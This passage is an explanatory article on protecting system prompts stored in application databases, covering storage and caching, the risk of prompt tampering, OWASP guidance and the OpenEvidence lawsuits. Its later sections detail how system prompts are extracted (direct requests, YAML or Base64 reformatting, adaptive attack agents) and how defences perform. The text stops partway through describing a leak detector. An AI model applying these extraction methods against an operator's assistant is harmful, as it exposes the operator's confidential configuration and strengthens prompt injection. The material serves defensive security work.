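# Securing system prompts stored in application databases

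## How a stored system prompt reaches the model

A system prompt is text that an application places before a user's messages when it calls a language model. It sets the model's job, the topics to avoid, the tools available and the form of the answers. The company or team that writes it, called the operator, usually builds on a model that another company trained and reaches it through a programming interface (API). The system prompt is the operator's main means of turning a general model into an airline's booking assistant or a bank's help desk. According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, operators typically address the model through the system prompt, which users may not be able to see. Terms vary between providers. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the operator is a "developer" who gives instructions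 in developer messages, and "system" messages are those that OpenAI itself adds.

Most of the text in leaked system prompts resembles an instruction manual, though people often read them for clues to a company's values. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) studied 407 prompts from 62 vendors, most of which outsiders had extracted or pieced together. About 58% of the words they classified dealt with tools and protocols, and about 5% with safety policy. Their automatic classifier got only 35 of 48 test passages right, so these shares are rough, but only very lopsided errors could close the gap. Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words, and prompts for narrow assistants inside a larger product averaged 1,368. They conclude that the documents are "closer to configuration files than value statements". Many companies treat the prompt as another setting,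 and companies keep settings in files and databases.

### One sequence of tokens

The operator's instructions and the user's question reach the model in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for a widely used open-source library, describes how this sequence is built. The application supplies a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. Software then joins the messages and inserts special tokens to mark where each one begins and whose it is.

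In one of Hugging Face's examples, the system message tells the model to talk like a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model receives a marker for the system role, the system message, a marker for the user role, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's reply. It then continues this text as it would any other.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) states the consequence formally, using *s* for the operator's trusted text and *u* for the user's. The model processes the joined sequence *s*‖*u*, and a single function *E* turns every token in it into a vector, a list of numbers. After that step, no tag distinguishes a trusted vector from an untrusted one. The role markers give the model a hint about who wrote what, but they are also tokens and go through the same *E*.

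Models learn in training to give the operator priority over the user, and some learn it badly. OpenAI ranks developer instructions above user instructions and trains its models to follow that ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models on 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as answering in a structured data format or in plain prose. Every model complied at least 94% of the time when given only one of the demands. When the system message made one demand and the user made the other, the models followed the system message in 10% to 96% of conflicts, depending on the model. The conflicts were over format and style and the models were fairly small, so the results are weak evidence of how the largest commercial models handle a safety rule. But they show that putting an instruction in the system message does not by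 itself guarantee that a model will follow it over the user's.

This weakness is the root of prompt injection, in which the model wrongly follows text in a user's message or retrieved content as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts it with SQL injection, an older flaw in which outside input becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the input separately from the command, so that the database never interprets it as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely, because a model only predicts the next token and does not inherently distinguish instructions from data.

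### The path of one request

A hypothetical insurer has a support assistant that handles 40,000 conversations a day. The assistant's system prompt is stored as a row in a table called `prompt_config`, in the same database as the customers' chat history. The table is the insurer's prompt store, and the row is a prompt record, which contains the prompt's text, a version number, the model settings and the list of tools the assistant may use. A customer asks the assistant whether a home policy covers a burst pipe.

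1. The application looks for the prompt record in its own memory. If its copy is less than 60 seconds old, it uses that copy. Otherwise it reads the row from the database again.
2. It fills in the variables. The stored text has gaps for details such as the customer's name and type of policy, and the application inserts the values for this customer.
3. It adds a description of each tool, for instance one that looks up a policy and one that opens a claim. The description tells the model what the tool does and how to call it.
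4. It searches the insurer's documents for passages about water damage and adds the best matches.
5. It sends all of this, with the conversation so far, to the model provider. The model either answers or asks for a tool, in which case the application runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again.
6. It saves the exchange to the chat history and writes a log of the call, often to an outside monitoring service.

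The hidden context is everything in the first four steps that the customer does not see. The system prompt is often the largest part of it. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on monitoring data from more than a thousand of the company's customers, estimated that system prompts made up 69% of all the text those customers sent to models in March 2026. The estimate uses character counts and includes policy definitions and tool guidance. The share is high partly because applications usually resend the instructions with every call, which also means that a change to the insurer's record can alter the assistant's behaviour halfway through a conversation.

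The last step can leave copies of the system prompt in logs. David C advises operators to log enough to spot an attack, potentially including the model's full input and output. An operator who logs the full input stores the system prompt again with each call, and the logs may have quite different access rules from the database.

### Where operators keep the prompt

The simplest place to store a system prompt is the source code. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes prompts that developers write into variables, functions or configuration settings, with placeholders that the application fills at runtime. Other operators keep prompts in a separate configuration file, a database table, or a managed prompt registry, which is a service for storing, editing and versioning prompts.

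| Place | How a change reaches users | Who can usually make it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | New software release | Engineers with access to the code | The code's version history |
| Configuration file | Restart or new release | Engineers and server administrators | Version history, if the file sits with the code |
| Database table | Next read of the row after the cached copy expires | Any account that can write to the table, perhaps including the application's own | None, unless the team builds one |
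| Managed registry | Next fetch after someone publishes a version or moves a label | Anyone with editing rights or a suitable access key | Numbered versions |

A registry is often a database table with more software around it. *Caching of Prompts in Client SDKs*, from the registry provider Langfuse, describes how an application checks its local cache, then calls Langfuse's API, which checks a second cache and finally queries a PostgreSQL database. Much of what protects or endangers the insurer's row therefore also applies to a registry, though someone else may be running the database.

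It is hard to say how many operators store their system prompts in a plain database row. Martins (2026), in *Prompt as a Data Type*, says that applications typically keep prompts outside the database, in unstructured form, and gives this as a reason for a system that treats prompts as database values. Surveys suggest that many teams build their own prompt management. For *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), the investment firm Amplify Partners asked more than 1,000 engineers which layers of their AI systems they had built and which they had bought. Prompt management was the layer they most often built and least often bought. In a separate Amplify Partners survey, 31% of respondents had no structured tool for managing prompts. A home-built prompt manager could easily be a table and an editing page, but neither result establishes how common that is.

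### Why teams load prompts at runtime

A database row and a registry both allow runtime loading, in which the application fetches the prompt record while it runs, so a change takes effect without a new release. The main attraction is speed, because prompts change often. In the Amplify Partners survey, 70% of respondents updated theirs at least monthly and one in ten did so daily. MLflow, an open-source platform for managing machine-learning projects, promotes its registry in *Prompt Registry for LLM and Agent Applications*. Its case is that when a prompt is in the code, even a minor change of wording needs a full release and only engineers can make it, although the people who know the subject best may work elsewhere in the company. At the insurer, a claims manager could correct a sentence about water damage through an editing page, without waiting for the software team.

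Runtime loading also lets one application serve several prompts. An operator that sells the same assistant to fifty companies can keep one row for each company and load the right one for each request. Experiments work in much the same way. In MLflow's *Prompt Registry*, each version is fixed, and movable labels called aliases, such as "production", point to whichever version is live. A team can compare two versions on real traffic, or return to an earlier one, by changing where an alias points. The example application in Databricks' *Use prompts in deployed apps* loads its prompt by alias, so moving the alias changes the instructions without changing the application's code.

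Applications cache the stored prompt because fetching it for every message would add a delay and make them depend on the store being up. Langfuse measured a median delay of only 37 milliseconds over 1,000 uncached fetches, so reliability is probably the better reason. An application with a cached copy can keep answering through a short outage. How long an application can safely keep a copy depends on whether the copy can go out of date. According to Microsoft's *Cache prompts*, MLflow keeps a numbered version indefinitely because it can never change, but keeps a prompt loaded by label for only 60 seconds by default.

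Langfuse also caches prompts for sixty seconds by default. The first request after that still gets the old prompt while the software fetches the new one in the background, so Langfuse warns that an update appears only on the second fetch after expiry. On a server that sat idle all night, the first customer of the morning can get yesterday's prompt. The insurer's cache is simpler and reads the row again once a minute has passed. About 28 conversations start in an average minute, so up to that many may open with the old wording after an edit, even when the edit is a repair.

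Langfuse also lets developers supply a fallback prompt for the rare case when the cache is empty and the service is unreachable. This is sensible, but the fallback is a second copy of the instructions and can stop matching the record in the store.

### What a change to data can now do

A single database command can change a system prompt stored in a database row, without the code review, automatic tests and software release that changing a prompt in the code normally requires. D'Angelo writes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that when prompts are editable rows, "database write access can change model behavior without a code deploy". D'Angelo draws this lesson from a 2026 incident in which a security firm reported breaking into the backend of McKinsey's internal assistant.

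Such a change is also easier to miss, because operations teams tend to look first at recent releases when an application misbehaves, and this change doesn't involve one. An XM Cyber researcher makes this point in The Hacker News about the managed prompts in Amazon's Bedrock service. Datadog observes more generally that a prompt change can shift an application's speed, cost and failure rate "without an obvious code change".

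Prompts stored in code do not necessarily get careful scrutiny. Tafreshipour and colleagues examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public code repositories, with data up to August 2024, and found that developers mentioned only 21.9% of them in the accompanying change notes. A registry that requires a second person's approval could well be stricter than a code repository where nobody reads the prompts. But the release process for code includes some review and history by default, whereas an operator has to add both to a database table.

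The insurer increases its risk by keeping the system prompt and the chat history in one database. Its application needs write access to the chat history. If it uses a single, unrestricted database account for everything, it can also write to `prompt_config`. An SQL injection flaw in an unrelated feature, such as a search box for past chats, might then let an outsider rewrite the assistant's instructions.

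### Unauthorised reading and unauthorised changing

Two different things can go wrong with a prompt record: someone reads it who should not, or someone changes it who should not.

Prompt leakage is the unauthorised reading of a system prompt, and it happens in two ways. In extraction, a person gets the model to reveal the prompt in its answers, which may take several attempts but requires only a chat window and no flaw in the database. In exposure, the software around the model discloses the prompt without the model's involvement, for instance through an open API, a badly protected log or the database itself. Restricting access to the database table doesn't prevent extraction, because the application still has to send the prompt to the model. Exposure can still happen through a log that anyone in the company can open, even if the model has been trained to keep its instructions confidential.

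Tampering, or changing a stored prompt without authorisation, resembles prompt injection because the model ends up following an attacker's words, but it puts the attacker in a much stronger position. Injected text arrives in a user's message or a retrieved document, where it competes with the operator's instructions, and it usually affects only the conversations that contain it. The model cannot distinguish altered text in the prompt record from the operator's own instructions. OpenAI specifies that the application, never the model, sets the role of each message, so whatever the record contains gets the operator's authority in every conversation that loads it.

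Models also give operators the benefit of the doubt. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat the operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, and to follow odd or restrictive instructions if a legitimate business might plausibly have a reason for them. Their example is an airline that forbids its assistant to discuss the weather. They want Claude to be more suspicious as the potential harm grows, which should help against a crude attack. That suspicion would help much less if someone changed the insurer's deadline for reporting water damage from thirty days to seven, because a seven-day deadline looks like an ordinary business rule.

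Exposure of the prompt and tampering with it need separate checks. Someone who stole the password to a read-only reporting account could read the insurer's prompt and chat history but could not change the assistant's behaviour. With the password to an account that has write access, the thief could change what the assistant tells every customer without reading the prompt first.

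## Deciding what a prompt is worth and what to keep out of it

How tightly the insurer should guard its prompt record depends on what an outsider would gain from reading it, which varies from line to line. A prompt can contain thousands of words that nobody would bother to steal and still include a password. So it makes sense to review the text line by line, asking who would want each line and what they could do with it that they cannot do already. Five lines from the insurer's prompt cover the main cases.

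| Line in the prompt | Kind | Who gains from reading it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask when the water first appeared before asking where it came from | Commercial know-how | A competitor | Copy an order of questions that the claims team spent months refining |
| Mark water-damage claims of up to £1,500 for immediate payment | Business rule | A dishonest customer | Claim £1,450, or try to talk the assistant into paying more |
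| Never discuss another customer's policy | Refusal rule | Someone looking for other people's data | Learn that the assistant can see other policies, and word a request to get round the rule |
| Find policies with `lookup_policy` and open claims with `open_claim` | Tool and system names | Someone planning a prompt injection | Name the right tool at the first attempt |
| The access key for the weather service, which confirms storms | Credential | Anyone | Use the service at the insurer's expense |

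The key is the most urgent problem because whoever has it can use the weather service directly, without tricking the model or reopening the chat window. The other four lines are useful only to someone who takes a further step, which the insurer can often block.

SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page for developers, describes an attacker who obtains the names and parameters of an application's tools. The attacker has no password and has not bypassed any restrictions, but now has specific targets for a prompt injection. In another SecureFlag example, a support assistant's prompt sends customers with a certain tier code to a premium service, and an attacker who learns the code poses as one of them. This works only if the application accepts a typed tier code without checking that the customer is entitled to it, which would be a flaw even if the code had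 never leaked.

Business rules vary in how much harm a leak would do. The insurer's thirty-day deadline for reporting water damage is in every customer's policy document, so leaking that line does no harm. The £1,500 limit is more sensitive because the insurer has never told customers about it. The line stating that limit may also be the only thing that stops the assistant from marking a £5,000 claim for payment. The insurer needs to know what would happen if the model didn't follow a line like this.

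The same check applies to the refusal rule. If `lookup_policy` can return any customer's policy, that one sentence in the prompt is all that protects everyone's data. The insurer hardly needs the rule if the tool returns only the logged-in customer's policy, and leaking it would then reveal nothing sensitive.

### OWASP's case against relying on secrecy

Security specialists tend to think that operators should not count on keeping any part of a system prompt hidden. The standard statement of this view is *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the seventh entry in the 2025 ranked list of risks for language model applications published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation. OWASP holds that a system prompt is not a secret and that operators should not use it as a security control. The harm from a leak comes from what the operator put in the prompt, such as a database password, or from letting the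 model enforce access rules.

Part of the argument is that hiding the wording achieves little, because someone who uses an application for long enough can work out many of its restrictions by seeing which requests the model refuses. At the insurer, a customer could find the payout limit by submitting claims of different sizes, without extracting any of the prompt.

One of OWASP's examples is a little confused. A bank chatbot's prompt sets a $5,000 daily transaction limit, and OWASP writes that this information allows attackers to exceed the limit. But knowing the limit does not help anyone exceed it if the bank's payment system checks every transfer. If the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer might get past it by persuading the model, whether or not they knew the limit. The example still supports OWASP's main point, because the bank's mistake was to leave enforcement to the model.

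OWASP also says that companies should keep internal decision rules confidential, which seems to conflict with its statement that the prompt is not a secret. The two are consistent if OWASP means that confidential information should be kept outside the prompt. That advice works for passwords but is much harder to follow for commercial know-how, because the model can follow the insurer's order of questions only if it is given that order. A competitor who copies the order hasn't broken into anything, so OWASP's account of the harm largely omits this kind of loss.

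### OpenEvidence's claim to a trade secret

OpenEvidence, whose AI answers doctors' clinical questions, took nearly the opposite view of its own prompt. In February 2025 it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) calls the system prompt one of the company's "crown jewels" and the product of years of investment and experiment. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway's chief medical officer registered with a Florida clinician's professional identifier and then, in November 2024, tried dozens of times to get the model to reveal its instructions.

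Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat in which the assistant kept replying that the question was outside its scope. It argues that OpenEvidence alleged only attempts, whereas the law requires that someone acquire, disclose or use the secret. It also objects that OpenEvidence never identified the secret, having compared the prompt to a blueprint and a brain but not shown the court the text, even under seal.

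The case depended on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law on stolen business secrets. Information qualifies only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. An operator could meet one condition and fail the other. As Pathway's lawyers put it, a company cannot turn public information into a trade secret "just by locking it in a safe".

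The law asks for reasonable protection, which is less than perfect protection, and courts look at the steps the owner took. OpenEvidence listed these:

- It gave access to the prompt only to the small handful of employees who worked on it.
- Every employee and consultant signed a confidentiality agreement.
- It encrypted its code.
- It trained the model to resist attempts at extraction, and it banned accounts that made them.
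- Its terms of use, by its own account, prohibited such attempts.

The first two limit what insiders can see and repeat, and courts have long experience with such measures. The difficulty is that the model may reveal the prompt to users in the chat window. Troutman (2025), a law firm, asked whether details can still be a trade secret if the model freely outputs them. Lawyers and academics disagreed in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, expected that a court would eventually find that a company had done enough to protect its prompt, even though a clever person could still get round its defences. Camilla Hrdy of Rutgers University doubted that a ban on reverse engineering could protect something the public can easily find out from the product. Trade-secret law generally permits reverse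 engineering, so much depends on whether extracting a prompt from a model counts as reverse engineering or as improper means. The allegedly borrowed identifier would have helped OpenEvidence argue that the means were improper, but a competitor who used an ordinary account honestly would be harder to sue.

James Grimmelmann of Cornell University questioned the value of OpenEvidence's prompt. He called system prompts "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model", and thought the company had exaggerated the damage. The leaked prompts that Patsakis and colleagues studied support this view. But those prompts came mostly from general products, and an assistant for doctors may well contain more detail that was hard to develop. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenEvidence's prompt does, since the company kept it out of the court file.

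No judge ruled on any of this. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October 2025 because Doximity, another health technology company, had bought Pathway. OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity over similar conduct and planned to pursue its complaints against Pathway in that lawsuit. It withdrew "without prejudice", so it kept the right to sue again.

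The Doximity case did not produce an answer either. The law firm Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* records the defendants' argument that any member of the public could have asked the assistant the same questions. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims, but its claim that the defendants had broken its terms of use survived a motion to dismiss. The defendants also admitted causing questions about a system prompt to reach OpenEvidence's platform. The two companies have since settled, according to Hughes's October report, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026). A third suit, against Veracity Health, had already ended in a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

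Gershenson and Pope (2026) conclude in *Trade Secrets 2026* that the Pathway case left open what "readily ascertainable" and "reasonable measures" mean for AI. An operator who wants legal protection for a prompt should therefore probably rely more on its contract with users than on trade-secret law. Steptoe suggests requiring users to click to accept terms that forbid extraction. This would address Pathway's argument that OpenEvidence's terms did not bind people who had never been asked to agree to them.

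Steptoe also recommends filtering the model's inputs and outputs, limiting repeated questions, encryption, logging and regular testing. Even if someone extracts the prompt, these measures could help show that the owner meant to keep it secret and took reasonable steps to protect it. The insurer would struggle to show this at present, because a confidentiality clause in the terms of use is weak evidence if half the engineering department can open the logs that contain the prompt.

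### Companies that publish their prompts

OpenEvidence went to court to protect its system prompt, but some leading AI companies publish theirs. Pathway's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic publishes system prompts in its documentation, and argued that OpenEvidence had not explained why its own prompt deserved more protection. xAI began publishing the prompts for its chatbot, Grok, after someone altered one without authorization in 2025.

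Anthropic loses little by publishing Claude's system prompt because it trains the model, and a competitor who copies the prompt still does not have Claude. The insurer rents its model, and a competing insurer could rent the same one and use the same prompt, so more of what distinguishes the insurer's assistant is in its prompt. But the competitor would still lack the insurer's customers, policies and claims records, and it could learn a good deal about the order of questions without the prompt by reporting a water leak to the assistant and noting what it asks.

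For xAI, the more plausible motive is trust. After an unauthorised change, outsiders have little reason to take a company's word about its assistant's instructions. If the prompt is published, they can compare it with the assistant's behaviour, though they still depend on the company to publish the text it really uses. Grimmelmann described getting a model to reveal its prompt as "a competitive sport", but publication removes most of the incentive because the prompt is already on the company's website.

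Large companies release their system prompts on purpose, which suggests that a well-written prompt can become public without disaster. The insurer does not have to publish its own, but if the idea alarms it, the useful next step is to identify which line causes the concern.

### What the 2026 OWASP edition added

OWASP released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 4 August 2026, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). It renamed the entry on system prompt leakage "Hidden Context Exposure" and moved it from seventh place to eighth. According to the security company Invicti's summary, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now covers the whole hidden context, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy text.

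An operator can remove sensitive material from the system prompt and still leave it elsewhere in the model's context. SecureFlag gives the example of a key in a tool's definition, which the model can reveal just as easily. Retrieved documents are probably the larger risk at the insurer. Its assistant might search a manual that teaches claims staff how to recognise fraud. Nobody wrote that manual for a prompt, but a customer who asks the right question could bring passages from it into the model's context. The insurer should sort the files its assistant searches by the same method as the prompt, and remove the manual from the search index.

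Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable", and adds that the new edition treats exposure mainly as a way to make other attacks worse. For instance, an attacker who knows the assistant's rules can write a better prompt injection. The severity of a leak therefore ranges from informational to critical, depending on what was in the context and what the attacker can reach with it. This is more useful than simply stating that a prompt is not a secret, because the operator can use it to decide what to examine after a leak. The insurer could treat a leak of its greeting and tone instructions as minor, but would have to treat a leak of a working key as an emergency.

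For the new edition, OWASP also used data that earlier editions lacked: 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote of practitioners counted for the rest. Eighth place therefore mostly reflects professional opinion, and it is little help in estimating what a leak would cost a particular company.

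SC Media, in a summary produced in partnership with OWASP, says that hidden context should not be the *sole* control for authorisation or policy. The insurer can therefore reasonably keep an access rule in the prompt so that the assistant behaves well in ordinary conversations, provided that something outside the model enforces the rule when the assistant does not.

### Moving out the key and the payout limit

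The weather key got into the insurer's prompt because an engineer gave the model a general tool for fetching web pages. To check for a storm, the model had to write out the whole web address, including the key. The insurer can fix this in four steps.

1. It replaces the general tool with a narrow one, `check_weather`, which accepts only a postcode and a date.
2. It puts the key in a secrets manager, a service that stores credentials and releases them only to approved programs.
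3. When the model asks for the weather, the application fetches the key, calls the weather service itself and passes back only the result.
4. It cancels the old key and issues a new one.

The last step is necessary even though the prompt now looks clean, because the old key is still in earlier versions of the prompt record and in every log that captured the full input. After the change, the model cannot reveal the key because the key never enters its context. The weather service checks the key to control access, and the application decides when to use it.

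The insurer still wants the payout limit applied, so it moves the figure into its claims system. The assistant can still call `open_claim` with a description and an amount, but it can no longer mark anything for payment. The claims system identifies the customer from the login, adds up their recent claims and pays if the total is within £1,500. Otherwise, it sends the claim to an assessor. The assistant receives only the outcome and tells the customer.

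If a customer then persuades the assistant that a manager has approved £5,000, the assistant passes on the request and the claims system sends it to an assessor like any other large claim. Adding up recent claims also stops the customer from splitting one large claim into four small ones. This is what OWASP means by enforcing critical controls outside the model, where they give the same result every time and an auditor can check them.

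After the move, a dishonest customer can still discover the limit by trial and error and then claim £1,450 for a carpet that was never wet. To catch this fraud, the insurer has to inspect a random sample of small claims, which it would need to do however well it hid the limit.

The same reasoning applies to the refusal rule. The application, not the model, passes the logged-in customer's identity to `lookup_policy`, so the tool cannot return anyone else's policy. The sentence about other customers can stay in the prompt to keep the assistant's replies polite. SecureFlag also recommends removing hints about roles and permissions from tool descriptions and giving each task only the tools it needs. For example, an assistant that only answers coverage questions does not need `open_claim`.

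### Safe to publish, dangerous to edit

The insurer's prompt now contains only a description of the job, the tone, the order of questions, the names of a few narrow tools and some rules that customers can already read in their policies. An attacker would learn little from it, though the company might still reasonably keep it private to avoid helping competitors.

An attacker who could *change* the prompt would be in a far better position than one who could only read it. For example, the prompt gives customers an emergency number for burst pipes, which is public and harmless to read. If an attacker replaces it with their own number, the assistant will send customers with burst pipes to a fraudster, who can then ask for their card details. The changes to the claims system help a little, because someone who can edit only the prompt can no longer change the payout limit. But the claims system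 checks payments, not what the assistant tells customers.

The insurer should give the prompt two ratings, one for the harm if a stranger reads it and one for the harm if a stranger rewrites it. Removing the key and the limit from the prompt lowers the first rating to almost nothing, but the second stays high as long as customers believe what the assistant tells them.

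## Testing how much of a prompt users can extract

Database access controls cannot stop customers from extracting the prompt through the chat, so the insurer should measure how much they can extract before it spends much on keeping the record secret.

Published success rates for prompt extraction range from 0% to 100%. Models differ, but researchers also define success very differently, so a rate means little without the scoring rule, the attacker's method and the number of attempts.

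### How people extract a prompt

The oldest method is to ask the model for its prompt. In early 2023 users recovered the instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat with simple questions, and Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito showed the same year that plain requests worked on a wide range of models. They still work. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned 41 models and counted the system prompts of 33 as extracted after a single request to describe their own instructions. The other eight models, mostly from OpenAI's GPT family, needed a longer conversation that started with harmless questions.

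A model that refuses a direct request may still comply if the attacker asks for the same text in another format. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system prompts, each containing something confidential, such as an access key, and kept the 46 that resisted direct requests. They then sent seven models the same short request repeatedly, changing only the format it named. Requests for YAML, a layout programmers use for settings files, produced a leak in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model. Requests for Base64, which encodes text as unreadable characters, produced one in 4% to 26%.

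Sahu and colleagues think the models treat such a request as a formatting task rather than a request for disclosure, which would explain why a familiar layout worked better than a disguise. The seven models were small or old by 2026 standards, so the rates are a poor guide to the best current models, but a company that wants a cheap support assistant could easily be using a similar model.

Attackers can also automate the search for a question that works. PLeak, a method from 2024, tuned its questions on a stand-in model before trying them on the real target. Zheng and colleagues instead gave a software agent 14 single-message techniques and 14 patterns for longer conversations, and let it learn which ones suited each target. Before every attempt the agent picks the technique *s* with the highest value of

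r̄ₛ + √2 · √(ln N / nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The second term is large for techniques that the agent has hardly used, so the agent keeps testing them while mostly repeating what works.

This adaptability helped most on harder targets. In a test with a known prompt and three attempts per model, PLeak's best result scored 0.77 for similarity to the real text on DeepSeek V3 and 0.45 on GPT-4o, where 1 means the same meaning. The adaptive agent scored 0.75 and 0.73. Raccoon, a fixed list of handwritten questions from 2024, scored 0.95 and 0.70, so a tester with a good list and no special software can get comparable results.

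The number of attempts matters too. On Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request scored about 0.80 with either three or ten attempts. The adaptive agent scored slightly lower with three attempts but reached 0.89 with ten.

In the last method, the attacker asks the assistant ordinary questions, such as what it can do, and has another model infer what instructions would produce the answers. The assistant has no reason to refuse, because it is never asked for the prompt, but the result is usually a loose description. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests several attacks on a GPT-4o chatbot with 150 system prompts, from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. Three methods that work from the assistant's answers recovered between 0.3% and 10% of the important terms in the prompt, such as tool names and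 rules. The paper's own attack, which asks about one section at a time and uses each recovered section to ask about the next, recovered 31%.

### Why the scores disagree

Exact match is the strictest score because it requires the attacker's text to be identical to the prompt. It is easy to check, but it gives a perfect translation of the prompt a score of zero.

Word overlap is a less strict measure. A common version, ROUGE-L recall, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the prompt and the answer, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the prompt. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, counted an attack as successful if this figure exceeded 0.9. They also asked a language model to judge whether each answer paraphrased the prompt. When they sent polite requests to GPT-5 mini, the success rate for the same answers was 0% by word overlap and 54%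 by the language model's judgments.

Word overlap can also give an inaccurate extraction far too high a score. In an example from Li and colleagues, the real prompt instructs an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A false version that instructs the agent to *refuse* to do each of these things scores 84 out of 100, while an accurate version with different wording and layout scores 27.

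Comparing the texts by meaning should fix this. Software turns each text into a vector and scores the angle between the two vectors, giving 1 when they point the same way. It is hard to know what counts as a low score, because two prompts for similar assistants resemble each other anyway. When Li and colleagues attacked an agent that operates a phone, one method scored 68% for similarity without recovering any important terms. A tester therefore needs a baseline, such as the score of a prompt that a colleague writes after reading only the insurer's website.

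Zheng and colleagues had no real prompt to compare with for most of the 41 models, so they measured whether answers were consistent across repeated attempts with one technique and across different techniques. Every model passed their threshold of 0.7, which is why they reported a 100% success rate. By their own grading, though, only 2% of the results were verbatim, 29% were detailed descriptions, and 68% gave little more than a basic identity and general principles about being helpful and harmless.

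Some of those models may have had little to reveal. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and developers who call a model this way normally supply the system prompt themselves. Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong company as their developer, an error that a real system prompt is unlikely to contain. A model can describe its training consistently without having any hidden text. The method looks better for Grok, which certainly had a system prompt. The version that Zheng and colleagues extracted had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published.

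For a security team, the most relevant score is how much the extracted text helps with another attack. Li and colleagues measured this with a prompt injection that tried to make the chatbot print a fixed phrase. The injection worked 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% of the time with the text from their best attack. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because they also changed the wording of the injection when they added the extracted text. Text from the method that recovered 0.3% of the important terms still raised the success rate to 41%, and so little correct information is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

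### What the defences gain and cost

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model not to reveal it. Zheng and colleagues tested one on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, using prompts they knew. The average similarity between the extracted and actual prompts fell from 0.72 to 0.68, though it rose slightly on Claude. Li and colleagues found a larger effect on GPT-4o, where the share of important terms that their attack recovered fell from 50% to 15%. Two of the methods that infer the prompt from the assistant's answers did no worse than before, presumably because they gave the model no request to refuse. The sentence is easy to add, so the insurer may as well include it, but it doesn't protect the prompt well enough to make it safe to put anything sensitive there.

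Longer protective text works better. When Zheng and colleagues added descriptions of the known types of attack to the system prompt, average similarity fell to 0.59. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite a vague request for confidentiality as explicit rules that overrode any instruction about format. YAML leaks then fell from 61% to 4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 63% on GPT-4.1 mini. Wording that protects one model may not protect another, so changing the model means testing again.

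Jawad and Brunel automated the writing of protective passages. A language model proposes five, software tests each one against 50 attack questions and a set of ordinary questions, and the model uses the scores to write five better ones. They compared the result with simpler defences on GPT-4.1 mini, using a separate set of attack questions. The figures are the share of attacks that their judge counted as leaks.

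| Defence | Standard attack questions | The same questions, asking for another language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 59% |
| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | 51% | Not tested |
| Decoy prompt placed before the real one | 41% | Not tested |
| Filter that blocks any five consecutive words from the prompt | 3% | 48% |
| Optimised protective text | 5% | 6% |

The optimised text did not noticeably harm ordinary answers, as measured by their similarity to reference answers from GPT-4o. Its main drawback is the computation needed to find it. Testing five candidates on 50 attack questions in each of ten rounds takes 2,500 calls, not counting the ordinary questions. An operator that edits its prompt every month would have to repeat at least some of that work. Jawad and Brunel warn that the protection may not extend to kinds of attack that the search never used.

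The output filter did best on the standard questions but almost failed when the attacker asked for a translation, because a French version of the prompt shares hardly any five-word sequences with the English one. In normal use, it would also block parts of the prompt that the insurer wants its assistant to repeat, including the emergency number for burst pipes and the deadline for reporting damage. To avoid this, the filter would need a list of sentences meant for customers.

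Another approach is to spot the attacker before the model answers. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built a detector called AdvGuard that works in three stages:

1. A small model rates each question on its own and blocks obvious attempts.
2. The software links each remaining question to the most similar earlier one in the session, if they are similar enough, and adds up the strength of the links. Someone who keeps rewording the same request builds up a large cluster.
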